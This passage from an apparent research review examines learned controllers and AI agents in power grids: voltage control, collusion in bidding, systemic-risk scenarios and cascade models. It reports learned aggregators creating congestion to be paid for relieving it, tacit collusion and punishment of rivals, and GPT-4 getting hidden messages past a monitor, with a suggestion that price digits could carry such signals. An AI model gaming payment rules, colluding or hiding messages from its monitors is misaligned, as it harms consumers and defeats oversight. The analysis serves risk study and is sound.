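In another of the simulated markets, a network company pays aggregators to relieve a congested line. Aggregators using learned policies increased their profit by planning extra battery charging that added to the congestion, which the company then paid them to relieve. With 24 learning aggregators, the share of hours in which the company bought relief rose from 5.0% to 18.7%. The policies had simply learned to maximise profit, like the hypothetical Dutch battery that deepens a shortage to raise the price. When the researchers excluded the extra charging from the measure of congestion, most of the effect disappeared.

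### Do learned controllers beat fixed rules?

The evidence on voltage control is mixed. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a set of simulated grid tasks, compares learned policies with a fixed proportional rule on a local network. With normal voltage limits, there were almost no violations even without control, though two of the learned policies wasted slightly less power than the fixed rule. With narrower limits, the same two policies also had fewer violations than the fixed rule, but a third had more. In *Reinforcement Learning for Vehicle-to-Grid Voltage Regulation* (2026), a learned controller for a car-charging hub did about as well as a fixed rule under light load, and neither prevented low voltage under heavy load.

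Dong and Cui (2026), in *Decentralized Gain Learning for Voltage Control via Local Trajectory Convolution*, report the clearest improvement. Their inverters keep a simple proportional rule and learn only its slope. Each inverter records its own voltage errors e for a while and then changes its slope k in proportion to

2 Σₜ Σₛ e(s) × e(2t − 1 − s) − λk

where t runs from 1 to the length of the planning period, s runs from 0 to t − 1, and λ penalises steep slopes. The formula multiplies each error by errors an odd number of steps away. If the voltage stays too high or too low, the products are positive and push the slope up. If the voltage hunts and its error changes sign at every step, they are negative and push it down. Dong and Cui prove that, in a simplified model of the network with steady power flows, these local records are enough to improve voltage across the whole network. The proof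 relies on the fact that, in this model, any two inverters affect each other's voltage equally.

| Simulation | Measure | No control | Fixed rule | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local network, narrowed limits | Steps per run outside the limits | 8.73 | 5.97 | 4.91 |
| Car-charging hub, light load | Hours of low voltage | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Car-charging hub, heavy load | Hours of low voltage | 17 | 17 | 17 |
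| Inverters that learn their slopes | Minutes a day outside the limits | – | 20.77 | 0.90 |

(The figures for the charging hub include the constraints of the cars' batteries.)

The last comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of learning, because the fixed slopes did not suit the heavy afternoon load and nobody adjusted them. An engineer might get part of the same improvement by choosing a separate slope for the afternoon.

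Joint training can help when controllers share an electricity network. In *Safe Decentralized Operation of EV Virtual Power Plant with Limited Network Visibility* (2026), a method that trains the controllers of car-charging stations together reduced voltage violations by about 45% and energy costs by up to 10.7% compared with the other methods tested.

Learning can also lower household peaks without creating new ones. In *Capacity-constrained demand response in smart grids using deep reinforcement learning* (2026), a learned policy pays three homes to use less when their combined demand approaches a limit. On the day shown in detail, it lowered their joint peak from 11.89 to 7.60 kW with no significant rebound afterwards. *Optimization without Future Compromises?* (2025) combines reinforcement learning with a method for households to coordinate their choice of consumption plans. A combined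 measure of demand peaks and inconvenience was about 36% lower than with a standard multi-agent learner. Both methods take account of total demand, which a home lacks information about if it responds only to a price.

None of these experiments controlled equipment on a real grid, although several used real measurements. Mamun and colleagues found that fewer than 12% of the papers they reviewed used hardware-in-the-loop tests, which connect physical equipment to a simulated grid. Such tests can reveal delays and faulty measurements that a pure simulation leaves out.

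### Keeping learned controllers stable

Researchers can build a stability condition into a learned controller. In *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control*, Cui, Li and Zhang (2021) designed a neural network whose correction is zero at the target voltage and grows with the error, with a slope that stays below a set limit. They prove that the system is stable near the target voltage under any policy that training produces within these limits. In their simulations, the constrained networks did better than both a linear rule and unconstrained neural networks. Dong and Cui apply the same kind of limit to slopes that keep changing during operation.

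These controllers add each correction to their previous output, so the spectral radius has to stay below two instead of one. With the Vermont sensitivities, a single inverter with a slope of 0.8 is stable, with a spectral radius of 1.24 or 1.29 depending on its location, but two such inverters together have a spectral radius of 2.5 and are unstable. Someone therefore has to know the network and recalculate the limits when a new inverter connects, even if the controllers learn only from local data.

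Penalising violations during training gives no such guarantee. In *PowerZooJax*, a version of the policy trained with an adjustable penalty reduced violations by only 9%, compared with 44% for the version without it. The jointly trained charging stations used a similar penalty and did well, so the effect of a penalty depends on the task and the rest of the method.

*Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (2025) found that learned controllers performed better as they exchanged more information. But Mamun and colleagues report that wireless links at the edge of the grid typically lose 2–8% of messages and take 50–200 milliseconds for a round trip. Controllers should therefore be designed to remain stable even when messages fail to arrive.

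A safety filter checks each action before the equipment carries it out. The one in *Converter-Grid Interaction Stability Guaranteed Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy Storage Systems* (2026) uses neural networks, trained on operating data, to estimate which combinations of voltage and current are stable. If a battery's policy selects an unstable combination, the filter changes it to a stable one. The estimate may be wrong in a disturbance unlike any in the data. A filter that checks devices one at a time can also miss their combined effect, so it would approve each of the two hunting inverters.

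Training each policy alongside different algorithms and fleet sizes, so that it does not depend on one group's behavior, could help with the problem in the mixed car fleet. But developers cannot include a competitor's future software, and the training groups are often small. The largest voltage-control network in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has 38 inverters. Rate and colleagues considered letting cars discard old experience so that they could adapt to new competitors. Solar output and demand vary with the seasons, so the cars would still have to keep at least a year of experience, which would make them slow to adapt.

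The last safeguard is a fallback to a fixed rule. Saman Zonouz, a security researcher quoted in Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026), argues for a grid that keeps operating safely when an AI system fails or an attacker compromises it. The fixed rule must also be safe when the whole fleet uses it. A faulty update could switch thousands of inverters to the fallback in the same minute, and they could start oscillating if engineers had chosen the rule's slope for only a few inverters.

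### Language-model agents

Most of the recent language-model agents for electricity grids carry out engineering studies. They choose simulation software, run it and report the results. One is GridMind, the co-pilot from Argonne National Laboratory. *How Do Tool-Augmented LLM Agents Perform on Real-World Energy Analytics Tasks?* (2026) cites two others, PowerChain and PowerDAG, which automate the analysis of local networks. *An Agentic Framework for Automated Power System Studies and Grid Connection Assessment* (2026) applies the approach to the studies that precede a new grid connection.

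*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such agents can complete a whole study. An agent receives a grid model, software tools and a limited number of checks. It must find dangerous combinations of failures, propose permitted remedies and submit a report with evidence. A hidden program then recalculates the physics. The limit on checks matters because a grid with 1,000 components has 499,500 possible pairs of failures.

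The agents differed in how well they found the most dangerous failures. They also differed in more basic ways, such as whether they formally submitted an answer, repeated earlier checks or supported their reports with evidence. An engineer who saw only the final answer could miss some of these problems.

This benchmark covers only the steady state, the grid's condition after it has settled, so it cannot detect hunting. Suppose an agent must choose a common slope for the two Vermont inverters and can calculate only the steady-state voltage. For an error that affects both inverters equally, a slope of 0.3 leaves about 52% of it in the steady state, and a slope of 0.5 leaves about 39%. The agent would choose 0.5, but at that slope the voltage swings grow and the voltage never settles. An agent that recommends inverter settings therefore also needs a tool that simulates how the voltage changes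 over time.

Testing one agent on one grid model also provides little evidence about how agents from different owners would interact. Some systems combine several language models, such as Grid-Agent, a multi-agent system for grid control. But agents that divide up one task are easier to coordinate than agents that work for competing companies. Pan and colleagues tested trading policies together, but those policies were trained by reinforcement learning and did not use language models.

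Language models may affect the grid more directly through household software. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a tutorial, cites a home energy system in which a language model schedules household appliances. The system is fully an AI agent if it carries out the schedule without asking the resident. If many homes used such agents with the same model and similar instructions, the agents could all choose the same cheap hour. They might also cancel the random delay in British car chargers for their owners.

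## The Fraunhofer scenario of AI agents trading and communicating in a smart grid

The experiments with learning controllers each cover a narrow task, such as charging cars or regulating voltage. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) instead imagine AI agents at every level of the grid in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*. They work at Fraunhofer FOKUS, a research institute in Berlin, and wrote the study for a project on AI risks funded by the German research ministry.

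In the Fraunhofer scenario, agents run the appliances, solar panels and battery in each home, and a home energy system coordinates them. The home either has a contract with a virtual power plant or trades on the open market through its own agent. Agents at the national level forecast demand, relieve congested lines and distribute reserves, while others trade across borders and help keep the grid's frequency stable.

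In this exploratory scenario, Darius and colleagues derive four patterns of failure from research on financial markets, machine learning and complex systems. They did not simulate the grid or estimate how likely a failure is or how many megawatts it would involve, and they leave prevention to later studies. Researchers can use the scenario to choose which mechanisms to test, but it is not evidence that any of these mechanisms would cause a blackout.

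### How the study classifies the patterns

Emergent behaviour is behaviour of a whole system that nobody could deduce from its separate parts. Darius and colleagues use Jochen Fromm's classification, and two of its types matter here. In type II, the parts produce a pattern that then influences them. Type II can be stable (IIa) or unstable (IIb). Type III has many feedback loops, some of which reinforce a change while others counteract it.

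| Pattern | Main feedback | Fromm's type | Category of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herding among traders | Reinforcing | IIb | Undesirable long-run behaviour |
| Tacit collusion | Reinforcing | IIb | Coalition-building |
| Several kinds of trading agent | Reinforcing and counteracting | III | Growing complexity |
| Self-made communication | Several linked loops | IIb and III | Communication |

The categories come from the study's taxonomy, which sorts 17 risks into seven groups. One of these risks, "lack of system-level safety", describes agents that are safe individually but unsafe together. It comes from the study's literature review and fits the recorded grid incidents better than any of the four patterns does.

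Fromm's types are less useful for predicting trouble on a grid, because they leave out the strength and delay of a response. The Iberian blackout fits type IIb well, since each disconnection led to more. But the Dutch batteries were counteracting an error, and only their number and speed made the loop unstable.

### Herding among trading agents

The herding pattern begins with a small piece of good news, such as a favourable forecast for renewable energy. Trading agents that analyse news buy in response, which raises the price. Other agents and human traders follow the trend. Trade media then report the rise, which attracts more buyers. The price rises above what the power is worth until a shock or a wave of selling brings it down.

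Darius and colleagues assume that the agents can process news in real time, place orders without human approval and learn from past trades. They cite Chang and colleagues, who found that participants in energy markets imitated one another more during extreme oil price swings and crises such as the COVID-19 pandemic. They don't expect mature agents to follow a trend indefinitely, but argue that even a short phase of imitation could do damage.

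A favourable forecast for wind or solar power is an odd trigger for the loop in the Fraunhofer scenario. It means more supply, which normally lowers the price, so a competent agent would sell. The loop could still start with a forecast of calm, cloudy weather, or run in the opposite direction with falling prices.

A harder problem is that a bubble needs buyers who expect to sell later at a higher price. Oil traders can store their purchase and wait, but someone who buys electricity for delivery between 18:00 and 19:00 has to resell it before trading closes, use it, or accept the imbalance price for the surplus.

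Suppose power for that hour is worth €80 per MWh and a herd of agents pushes the price to €120. Power stations that can produce for €90 or €100 have a reason to sell, which slows the rise. If the agents still hold 500 MW when trading closes, the power stations deliver it but nobody has planned to use it, so the grid has a 500 MW surplus. At an imbalance price of €40, the agents lose €80 on each megawatt-hour, or €40,000 in total.

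A bubble in the price of a single hour's power can therefore last only until trading for that hour closes. A bubble in contracts for next year could last much longer, because the price is not tested against actual supply and demand until delivery. Such a bubble would harm companies and their customers, but it would not immediately change how much power any plant produces.

The unsold 500 MW is the most direct way for a price disturbance to become a physical one. It is manageable by itself, because it is a sixth of the reference incident for continental Europe and would build up as power stations moved to their new schedules. A price disturbance can also affect the grid more slowly, through batteries. If a false price peak at 17:00 leads them to discharge, they may be empty at 19:00, when the grid needs them.

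Darius and colleagues compare the end of a bubble to the "flash crash" of 2010. According to Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, US shares lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, and later research found that high-speed trading algorithms had contributed to the crash but not caused it. The comparison supports the idea that automated traders can amplify a price movement. It is weaker evidence about blackouts because shares, unlike electricity, are not traded for delivery at a set hour, and a fall in their price does not lead power stations to change their output.

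### Tacit collusion in bidding

Tacit collusion means that competitors keep prices high without agreeing to. In the scenario, one company's bidding algorithm raises its price slightly. A rival's algorithm detects the increase and learns that matching it earns more than undercutting it. The first algorithm then learns that the increase was profitable and keeps the higher price or raises it again. This requires both algorithms to observe market prices or rival bids, adapt quickly and optimize for profit.

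Darius and colleagues also describe a "hub-and-spoke" arrangement, in which competitors buy their pricing software from the same supplier. Their example is the US case against RealPage, whose rental software allegedly helped landlords align rents. They cite warnings from the OECD and the British energy regulator Ofgem about algorithmic collusion.

Darius and colleagues take their quantitative evidence from *Tacit algorithmic collusion in deep reinforcement learning guided price competition* (Paudel and Das, 2024), which simulates competing car-charging companies. The companies buy electricity on the day-ahead and real-time markets, store some of it in batteries, and use reinforcement learning to set their prices. On an index where 0 means perfect competition and 1 means full collusion, the results ranged from 0.14 to 0.45. Darius and colleagues call this clear evidence of moderate collusion.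 But the results concern the prices drivers pay at charging stations, and high prices alone can't show whether companies are coordinating or have few competitors.

In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) tried to separate these explanations. They trained four simulated generators to bid in a market with seven locations, using 18 combinations of demand, production costs and line capacity. Each generator had access to its own results and the prices at all seven locations, but not to its rivals' bids. Prices rose well above the competitive level when line limits applied, and usually only modestly when they didn't.

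The researchers then picked the three most informative cases and forced one generator to maximise its immediate profit. In the two cases with low demand, at least some of its rivals lowered their bids, which cut its profit, and later returned to their old strategy. This looks like punishment for the deviation, and it disappeared when the researchers removed the agents' memory and most of the weight they gave to future profit. In the medium-demand case, the rivals never punished the generator, so the high prices there probably came from congested lines that left some customers with few suppliers.

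Congestion also explains part of the high prices in the two low-demand cases, because bids did not generally fall when the agents lost their memory. The set-up favoured collusion in other ways. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou adapted a test market designed to allow strong collusion and kept demand constant throughout each run. During training, the software that evaluated each generator's choices could use information about the whole market, which real competitors would not share.

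### Shared bidding software in Australia

*Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) provides evidence from a real market in a study of large Australian batteries. The owners set goals and limits, and software calculates and submits the bids. Two products, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, handle bidding for two-thirds of the battery capacity whose software Eschenbaum could identify.

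Eschenbaum tested whether a battery's bids fit the aim of maximising

own profit + λ × profit of rivals' batteries that use the same software

Suppose a battery could earn another $100 by selling more power, but this would lower the price and cost those rivals $150. The battery sells if λ is 0 but holds back if λ is 1, because the group would lose $50. During the evening peak, the estimated λ was close to 1, but only where one product controlled between about 30% and 70% of the battery capacity offered near the market price. There was no sign of the effect below 30%, and above 70% there were too few separate owners for a reliable test.

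Eschenbaum compared each group with artificial groups of similar batteries that used different software. The real groups explained the bids better in all 500 comparisons, so coincidence is unlikely. The estimated cost to consumers is $5.5 million a year. The comparisons support the hub-and-spoke version of the scenario more than the one in which independent agents learn to cooperate. Because the test infers behaviour from bids, it cannot show whether the software follows an optimisation or a learned policy, or whether anyone intended the result.

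Darius and colleagues say collusion also endangers grid stability, but the evidence for that is much weaker. A battery offered at too high a price is still connected, and the operator can use it by paying that price. Eschenbaum found no sign of coordinated profit-seeking in the markets for frequency services.

Batteries with the same software changed their bids at similar times, which matters more for stability. This pattern grew stronger after July 2025, when Australia began publishing how much energy the batteries in each region held. The same reform helped batteries save energy for hours of scarcity, so withholding the data would also do some harm. In Australia, a central calculation uses the bids to set output for each five-minute period. Batteries that respond directly to an imbalance price, as in the Netherlands, skip this step, so their shared decisions affect the grid directly.

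The study's further claim that herding and collusion amplify each other is doubtful. Companies can sustain high prices only if they notice when a rival undercuts them, and this is harder when prices are swinging for other reasons.

### Markets with several kinds of trading agent

In the third pattern, agents with different strategies interact. Herding agents follow trends, while contrarian agents sell when the price looks too high and buy when it looks too low. Manipulative agents make small purchases to imitate the start of a trend, wait for the herd to push the price up, then sell. Darius and colleagues expect bubbles of different sizes to form and collapse continually. They call the result chaotic, meaning that tiny initial differences lead to very different outcomes.

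The pattern requires agents that can recognise and exploit one another's strategies. The study cites research on trading agents that manipulate market sentiment. It also compares trend followers and contrarians to natural systems in which one process spreads a change and another suppresses it. It gives no example from an electricity market.

A simple model shows what contrarians can and can't do. Let x be the difference between the price and its fair value, a the strength of the trend followers and b the strength of the contrarians:

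x(t+1) = x(t) + a × [x(t) − x(t−1)] − b × x(t)

Suppose the price starts at its fair value and then jumps by €10. With a and b both at 0.5, the next differences from fair value are €10, €5, €0 and −€2.50, and the disturbance dies out. With a raised to 1.2, they are about €17, €17, €8, −€6, −€20 and −€27, and the swings keep growing. If a is above one, no value of b can prevent this. Contrarians can turn the price around, but the trend followers then amplify the movement in the other direction.

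These swings are regular, not chaotic; chaos would require something more, such as agents that change strategy as they learn. Hammond and colleagues report that in theoretical studies many groups of learning agents behave chaotically, and larger groups do so more often, but they knew of no case among the most advanced AI systems. A grid operator would still have to worry about regular swings if plants and batteries followed the price.

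Manipulation is the most plausible part of this pattern. Hammond and colleagues report that one agent trained only for profit learned to distort a financial benchmark. In Pan and colleagues' simulation, aggregators learned to profit from congestion by exploiting a payment rule, without needing to deceive a herd of other agents.

### Messages that humans cannot read

In the fourth pattern, agents that each see only part of the grid have to cooperate, for example to keep the voltage stable. They learn to exchange short signals whose meaning nobody has defined. These signals work well in familiar conditions but may fail in an unusual disturbance. Engineers can't read them, so they struggle to notice a fault or an attacker who has learned to send false ones. Coordination then breaks down, and the failure spreads through the grid and the communication networks that depend on it.

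This can happen only if the agents learn together, have a channel on which they can send arbitrary signals, and are rewarded for using it well. Darius and colleagues also assume that the agents keep changing the signals while in service.

Simulated agents have developed such signals in games and other cooperative tasks. For electricity, Darius and colleagues cite a method by Zhang and colleagues that lets controllers decide when a message is worth sending, which reduced communication by up to 30–40% without harming voltage stability. They also cite experiments in which an attacker planted hidden triggers that made cooperating agents choose the worst possible action. Their examples of real damage, neither of which involved a language invented by AI agents, are the 2015 cyberattack in Ukraine, which cut power to about 225,000 households, and the Italian blackout of 2003.

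Darius and colleagues do not name any working grid that lets agents invent their own protocol. Grid equipment normally uses standard formats in which each field has a defined meaning, such as IEC 61850 in substations. Competing companies also have little reason to train their agents together. Agents are most likely to invent a protocol within one supplier's fleet, where thousands of batteries already communicate with the same cloud service and the supplier controls both the batteries and the service.

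A fixed format does not fully prevent hidden communication. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4, now an old model, got hidden messages past an equally capable monitor 26% of the time. Weaker models succeeded less often, so newer ones may succeed more often. A bidding agent could similarly hide a signal in the last digits of its prices.

Agents may not need hidden messages to coordinate. In Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's study, generators punished a rival using only public prices and their own results, so a ban on unreadable protocols would not have prevented it.

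Unreadable messages between agents would also make an investigation harder, though operators could still measure the resulting power and voltage. Investigators already have a similar problem with ordinary automation. After the 2019 British outage, Ofgem could not check the settings of many small generators, even though these followed fixed rules.

### What Hammond and colleagues add

Hammond and colleagues cover AI agents in general and discuss energy only in passing. They expect agents to spread to energy management and list power grids among the places where agents that adapt to one another could cause instability. They also mention research in which consumers could cause blackouts by spreading coordinated false information about energy use. None of their 13 case studies concerns a power grid.

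They distinguish failures by the agents' goals. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but choose incompatible actions. Collusion is cooperation that harms others. Conflict is a failure to cooperate between agents with different goals, so the overshooting Dutch batteries count as conflict even though their owners were not hostile to one another.

The warning about shared models applies more directly to the grid than most of the Fraunhofer scenario does. Many agents may soon depend on a few underlying AI models, so a weakness in one model could affect products that look unrelated, such as household energy apps from different companies.

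Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators could require pauses or a return to earlier strategies when agents behave abnormally. They also suggest staggering updates and limiting how many agents interact. A pause is easier to apply to a stock exchange than to a grid. If batteries discharging 1,000 MW all stopped in the same second, they would create a shortage of 1,000 MW, so they would have to reduce their output gradually. Staggered updates fit the grid better, though, as with inverter firmware, they catch only faults that appear quickly.

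### Is this only a control problem?

Grid engineers can reasonably reply that the scenario describes, under new names, problems they already know how to handle. A surplus of 500 MW has the same effect whether a language model, a timer or a human trader caused it. Engineers can hold reserves, limit how fast equipment changes its output and stagger its responses without understanding why a controller acts. Darius and colleagues mention reserves but never calculate whether a disturbance would exceed them. The recorded incidents also support the engineers' view, because none required an AI agent and the remedies were mostly better settings and limits.

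Many of the engineers' remedies, however, depend on knowing how equipment will respond. An inverter with a fixed rule behaves the same way in every test unless someone changes its settings, but a learned policy may respond differently after retraining or when another agent does something unusual. In Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's experiment, the agents' ordinary bids revealed little about whether they would punish a rival. This became clear only when the researchers forced one generator to deviate. Eschenbaum's results also indicate that an operator could not tell from a list of owners which batteries act as a group.

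The engineers' argument is stronger for sudden disturbances. If separate equipment prevents a 1,000 MW fleet from changing its output by more than 100 MW a minute, the limit holds whatever the fleet's agents have learned. But, as with TenneT's proposed speed limit, the total change allowed per minute still grows with the number of fleets.

Such a limit does little against slower strategies, like creating congestion for payment or holding back energy to raise the price. To find these strategies, an operator or regulator would have to test the agents together, including cases where one breaks its usual pattern, and repeat the tests when a supplier retrains its policy.

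## What cascade models and reliability standards can predict

Whether AI agents could cause a blackout depends on how often many of them would fail or act together, and on how far the disturbance would then spread. Grid planners simulate possible failures, and researchers have built models of cascades and compared some of them with years of outage records. These simulations and models require information about how each piece of equipment behaves and which pieces are likely to fail together. Planners often don't have either kind of information for privately owned software that changes with every update.

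### How planners test a grid

A planner begins with a computer model of the grid in one situation, such as a cold evening with high demand, and a list of contingencies. Each contingency is the loss of one or more components, such as a line or a power station. The planner then runs a power-flow calculation to find where the electricity goes once the grid has settled, which lines are overloaded and where the voltage is out of range. For some contingencies, the planner also runs a dynamic simulation of how generators, inverters and relays behave in the first seconds after the loss, in steps of a few milliseconds.

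This test can miss controllers that act alike, such as the backup systems of the Virginia data centres, because nobody has listed them as a group. Planners can't test every combination, because a hundred aggregators can form about 10³⁰ different groups. Instead, they have to find out which aggregators share a supplier, a price signal or a forecasting model.

The model can also describe the devices wrongly. Planners combine the devices on a local network, such as rooftop inverters, into a few equivalent ones at the substation where that network meets the transmission grid, and assume settings for them. If those settings are wrong or out of date, the result will be wrong for any contingency in which they matter.

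FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026) tightened US rules on these models. Planners must compare their models with the grid's actual behavior at least every 24 months, both in a steady state and during a local disturbance. A supplier that updates its software monthly could release 24 versions between two checks. Each comparison also tests only the conditions that occurred, so Germany's 50.2 Hz inverters would have passed in any year when the frequency stayed below that level.

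The new definition of a distributed energy resource covers generators and storage that can supply power. It leaves out demand response, which FERC says planners typically include in their assumptions about load. A fleet of ordinary car chargers therefore falls outside the definition, even though 1,000 MW of chargers switching off changes the balance of supply and demand as much as 1,000 MW of batteries starting to discharge.

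Six grid operators, including PJM and ERCOT, objected to an exemption that lets owners of existing plants, and of plants already in the connection process, omit a detailed model of the electrical waveform if the manufacturer no longer supports one. They argued that they could not accurately assess a grid with many inverters without these models. NERC replied that owners would have to stress their own plants to build such a model, which could endanger reliability, and that planners could use a generic model with values from similar plants. FERC agreed with NERC. A generic model can reasonably represent an inverter of standard design, but a learned policy may have no close equivalent, because its responses depend on the data and rewards used to train it.

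### One shared cause among a hundred aggregators

Suppose 100 aggregators control 50 MW each, and each has a 1% chance of dropping out in any given hour. On average the grid loses one of them, or 50 MW. To exceed the 3,000 MW reference incident for continental Europe, at least 61 must drop out in the same hour. If they fail independently, the probability is about

C(100, 61) × 0.01⁶¹ × 0.99³⁹ ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁹⁵

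where C(100, 61) is the number of ways to choose 61 aggregators from 100. In practice, this never happens.

Now suppose 5% of each aggregator's failures have a shared cause, such as a faulty update, that disables all 100 at once. Each aggregator is as reliable as before, and the average loss is still 50 MW. But the probability of the shared cause occurring is 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.0005, in each of the year's 8,760 hours, so the grid loses all 5,000 MW about 4.4 times a year.

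Discovering this requires comparing the times of failures across companies. An aggregator's own records would show about 88 failures a year, and the four or so that it shared with every other aggregator could look just like the rest.

In this example, expected reserve shortfalls would exceed ENTSO-E's limit of one in 20 years if more than about one in 1,750 failures had the shared cause.

Using different suppliers helps a great deal. If half the aggregators use one supplier and half use another, and each shared cause affects only one supplier's customers, large failures become twice as frequent but remove only 2,500 MW each, which the reserves can cover. Both suppliers would fail in the same hour only about once in 460 years, unless they relied on the same cloud service or AI model.

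### What outage records show

Real outages spread less often, but over longer distances, than dramatic blackouts suggest. *Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2015) analysed 10,942 automatic line outages from 14 years of a North American utility's records. An outage an hour or more after the previous one started a new cascade, and within a cascade, a gap of more than a minute started a new "generation" of outages. Of the resulting 6,687 cascades, 84% ended with the first generation.

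Once a cascade spread past its first generation, it was much more likely to continue. The researchers' counts imply that the first generation led to a second in 16% of cases, while each later generation led to another in 55%. Storms probably explain part of the difference, because they can bring down lines for hours without one outage causing the next, and sorting outages by time can't distinguish these from outages caused by earlier ones.

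Between one generation of a cascade and the next, the outage returned to the same line in 23% of cases, moved to a neighbouring line in 17%, and appeared further away in the remaining 60%. Half of all steps covered more than 100 miles of line. When a line trips, its power moves to parallel routes that may be far away, so a model in which failures spread only to neighbours misses most of these steps.

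Blackout sizes also differ from what independent failures would produce. *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* found that in North American records, the number of blackouts above a given size is roughly inversely proportional to that size, which is a power law. Under this pattern, a grid that lost more than 500 MW ten times a year would lose more than 5,000 MW about once a year. If the number instead fell exponentially, by 63% for every additional 500 MW, a loss above 5,000 MW would occur only once in about 800 years.

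The same paper concludes that large blackouts carry much more total risk than small ones. Whether this holds depends on how one measures size. Let the probability density of a blackout of size x fall as x⁻ᵃ. Each tenfold range of sizes then contributes 10²⁻ᵃ times as much to the total loss as the range below it. *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (2023) lists values of a from several regions:

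| Region | Measure of size | a | Contribution relative to the range below |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | Energy not supplied | 1.3–2.0 | 5.0–1.0 |
| New Zealand | Energy not supplied | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Europe | Energy not supplied | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| China | Energy not supplied | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Norway | Power lost | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| North America | Power lost | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Europe | Power lost | 2.1 | 0.8 |

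Large blackouts dominate in most of these records when blackouts are measured by energy, but the evidence is mixed when they are measured by power. Very large blackouts are rare, so a handful of events can noticeably change these estimates.

### The OPA model and its critics

The OPA model offers an explanation for the power law by simulating a grid on two time scales. On the fast time scale, a few lines fail at random, and an optimiser adjusts generation to meet demand within the limits of the remaining lines, cutting off customers if necessary. Lines that are now heavily loaded may then fail, and the calculation repeats until no more do. On the slow time scale, demand grows a little each day and engineers strengthen the lines that failed in blackouts.

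Growing demand uses up the grid's spare capacity, and repairs after blackouts restore some of it. In the model, these two forces keep the grid close to the point where a small failure can grow to any size. Physicists call this self-organised criticality. If better control software prevents small overloads, operators can run the lines closer to their limits, which leaves less margin when something large goes wrong. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, cite earlier work suggesting that engineering a grid to suppress small blackouts can increase the risk of large ones.

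Cascade models can match real data fairly well. *Exploring cascading outages and weather via processing historic data* (2017) added weather to a 1,553-node OPA model of the western North American grid. The simulated distribution of disconnected load then closely followed the observed one, and the rate at which outages spread matched better than before. But the researchers had adjusted the weather settings to fit the records, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

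A good match doesn't prove the explanation is right, because other mechanisms can also produce a power law. *Scale-free cascading failures* (2024) reports that there is too little statistical evidence that real grids organise themselves this way.

Small modelling choices also affect the result. Suppose two overloaded lines lie one behind the other on the same route. If the first trips, power stops flowing along that route and the second is no longer overloaded. Removing all overloaded lines at once therefore produces two failures, while removing them one by one produces only one. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) found that removing lines one by one makes large blackouts smaller and rarer. At intermediate levels of protection, blackout sizes then roughly follow a power law, whereas with simultaneous removal they form two separate groups.

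The OPA model's main limitation for studying AI agents is that it uses a single optimiser for the whole grid. It does not represent competing companies with their own goals.

### Branching processes

A branching process ignores the physics and counts outages as if they were descendants in a family tree. Each outage causes λ further outages on average, where λ is the propagation rate. If λ is below one, a cascade that begins with one outage reaches an average total of 1 / (1 − λ). Large cascades become much more likely as λ approaches one. If the number of further outages follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of random events, the results are:

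| Propagation rate λ | Average total outages | Chance of reaching 20 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | About 1 in 280 million |
| 0.5 | 2 | About 1 in 1,200 |
| 0.9 | 10 | About 1 in 9 |

Engineers can estimate λ from ordinary, mostly small cascades, so they don't have to wait for a catastrophe to estimate the risk of one. This works only if λ stays the same as a cascade grows. In Dobson and colleagues' records, the chance that a cascade would continue rose sharply after the first step, so an estimate based only on first steps would greatly understate the risk.

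Engineers can also count several kinds of failure at once. Suppose each line outage causes an average of 0.5 further line outages and makes 0.4 fleets of batteries drop out, while each fleet that drops out causes 0.4 line outages and 0.3 further fleet failures. In matrix form, the averages are

M = [0.5 0.4; 0.4 0.3]

The largest eigenvalue of M, 0.81, now replaces λ. One line outage leads to an average total of 5.8 failures, compared with two if lines could affect only other lines. A planner who recorded lines and fleets separately would see two mild problems and miss the more serious combined one. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages With Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) found the same effect in simulations of a 118-node grid. The estimate put the grid closer to the critical point when it included the links between line outages, disconnected load and isolated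 nodes.

A branching process models the number of further failures that each failure causes. It can therefore describe controllers that trip one another, but not a battery fleet that overshoots and then reverses, because nothing has failed in that case.

### Models that include the grid's dynamics

OPA models simulate a cascade as a series of settled grid states, and branching models simulate it as a series of outage counts. Both leave out the swings in voltage and frequency between steps, which can determine the outcome. A model that included only line overloads would not have predicted the Iberian blackout, which spread through rising voltage.

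A dynamic cascade model solves the swing equation for each generator together with equations for voltage and control equipment, and simulates each relay acting once its threshold and time delay are reached. The review *Cascading Failures in Power Grids* (2022) cites one such model from 2016. Dynamic models can in principle reproduce inverters tripping together and voltage controllers overcorrecting.

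Dynamic simulations need more computing time and data than simple power-flow models. Suppose a severe cascade follows one disturbance in 10,000. A planner who wants to see about ten examples needs 100,000 runs. On one computer, these would take under three hours with a power-flow model that needs a tenth of a second per run, but 69 days with a dynamic model that needs a minute. The dynamic model also needs the settings of every important controller and relay, and one wrong delay can change the simulated outcome from stable to collapse. Dynamic models are therefore better suited to replaying a known disturbance, or testing a suspected one, than to estimating how often large blackouts occur.

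### Does a control network make the grid more fragile?

Grid controllers rely on communication equipment that itself needs electricity. Researchers disagree about whether this mutual dependence makes large failures more likely, mostly because they assume different things about what happens when a link fails.

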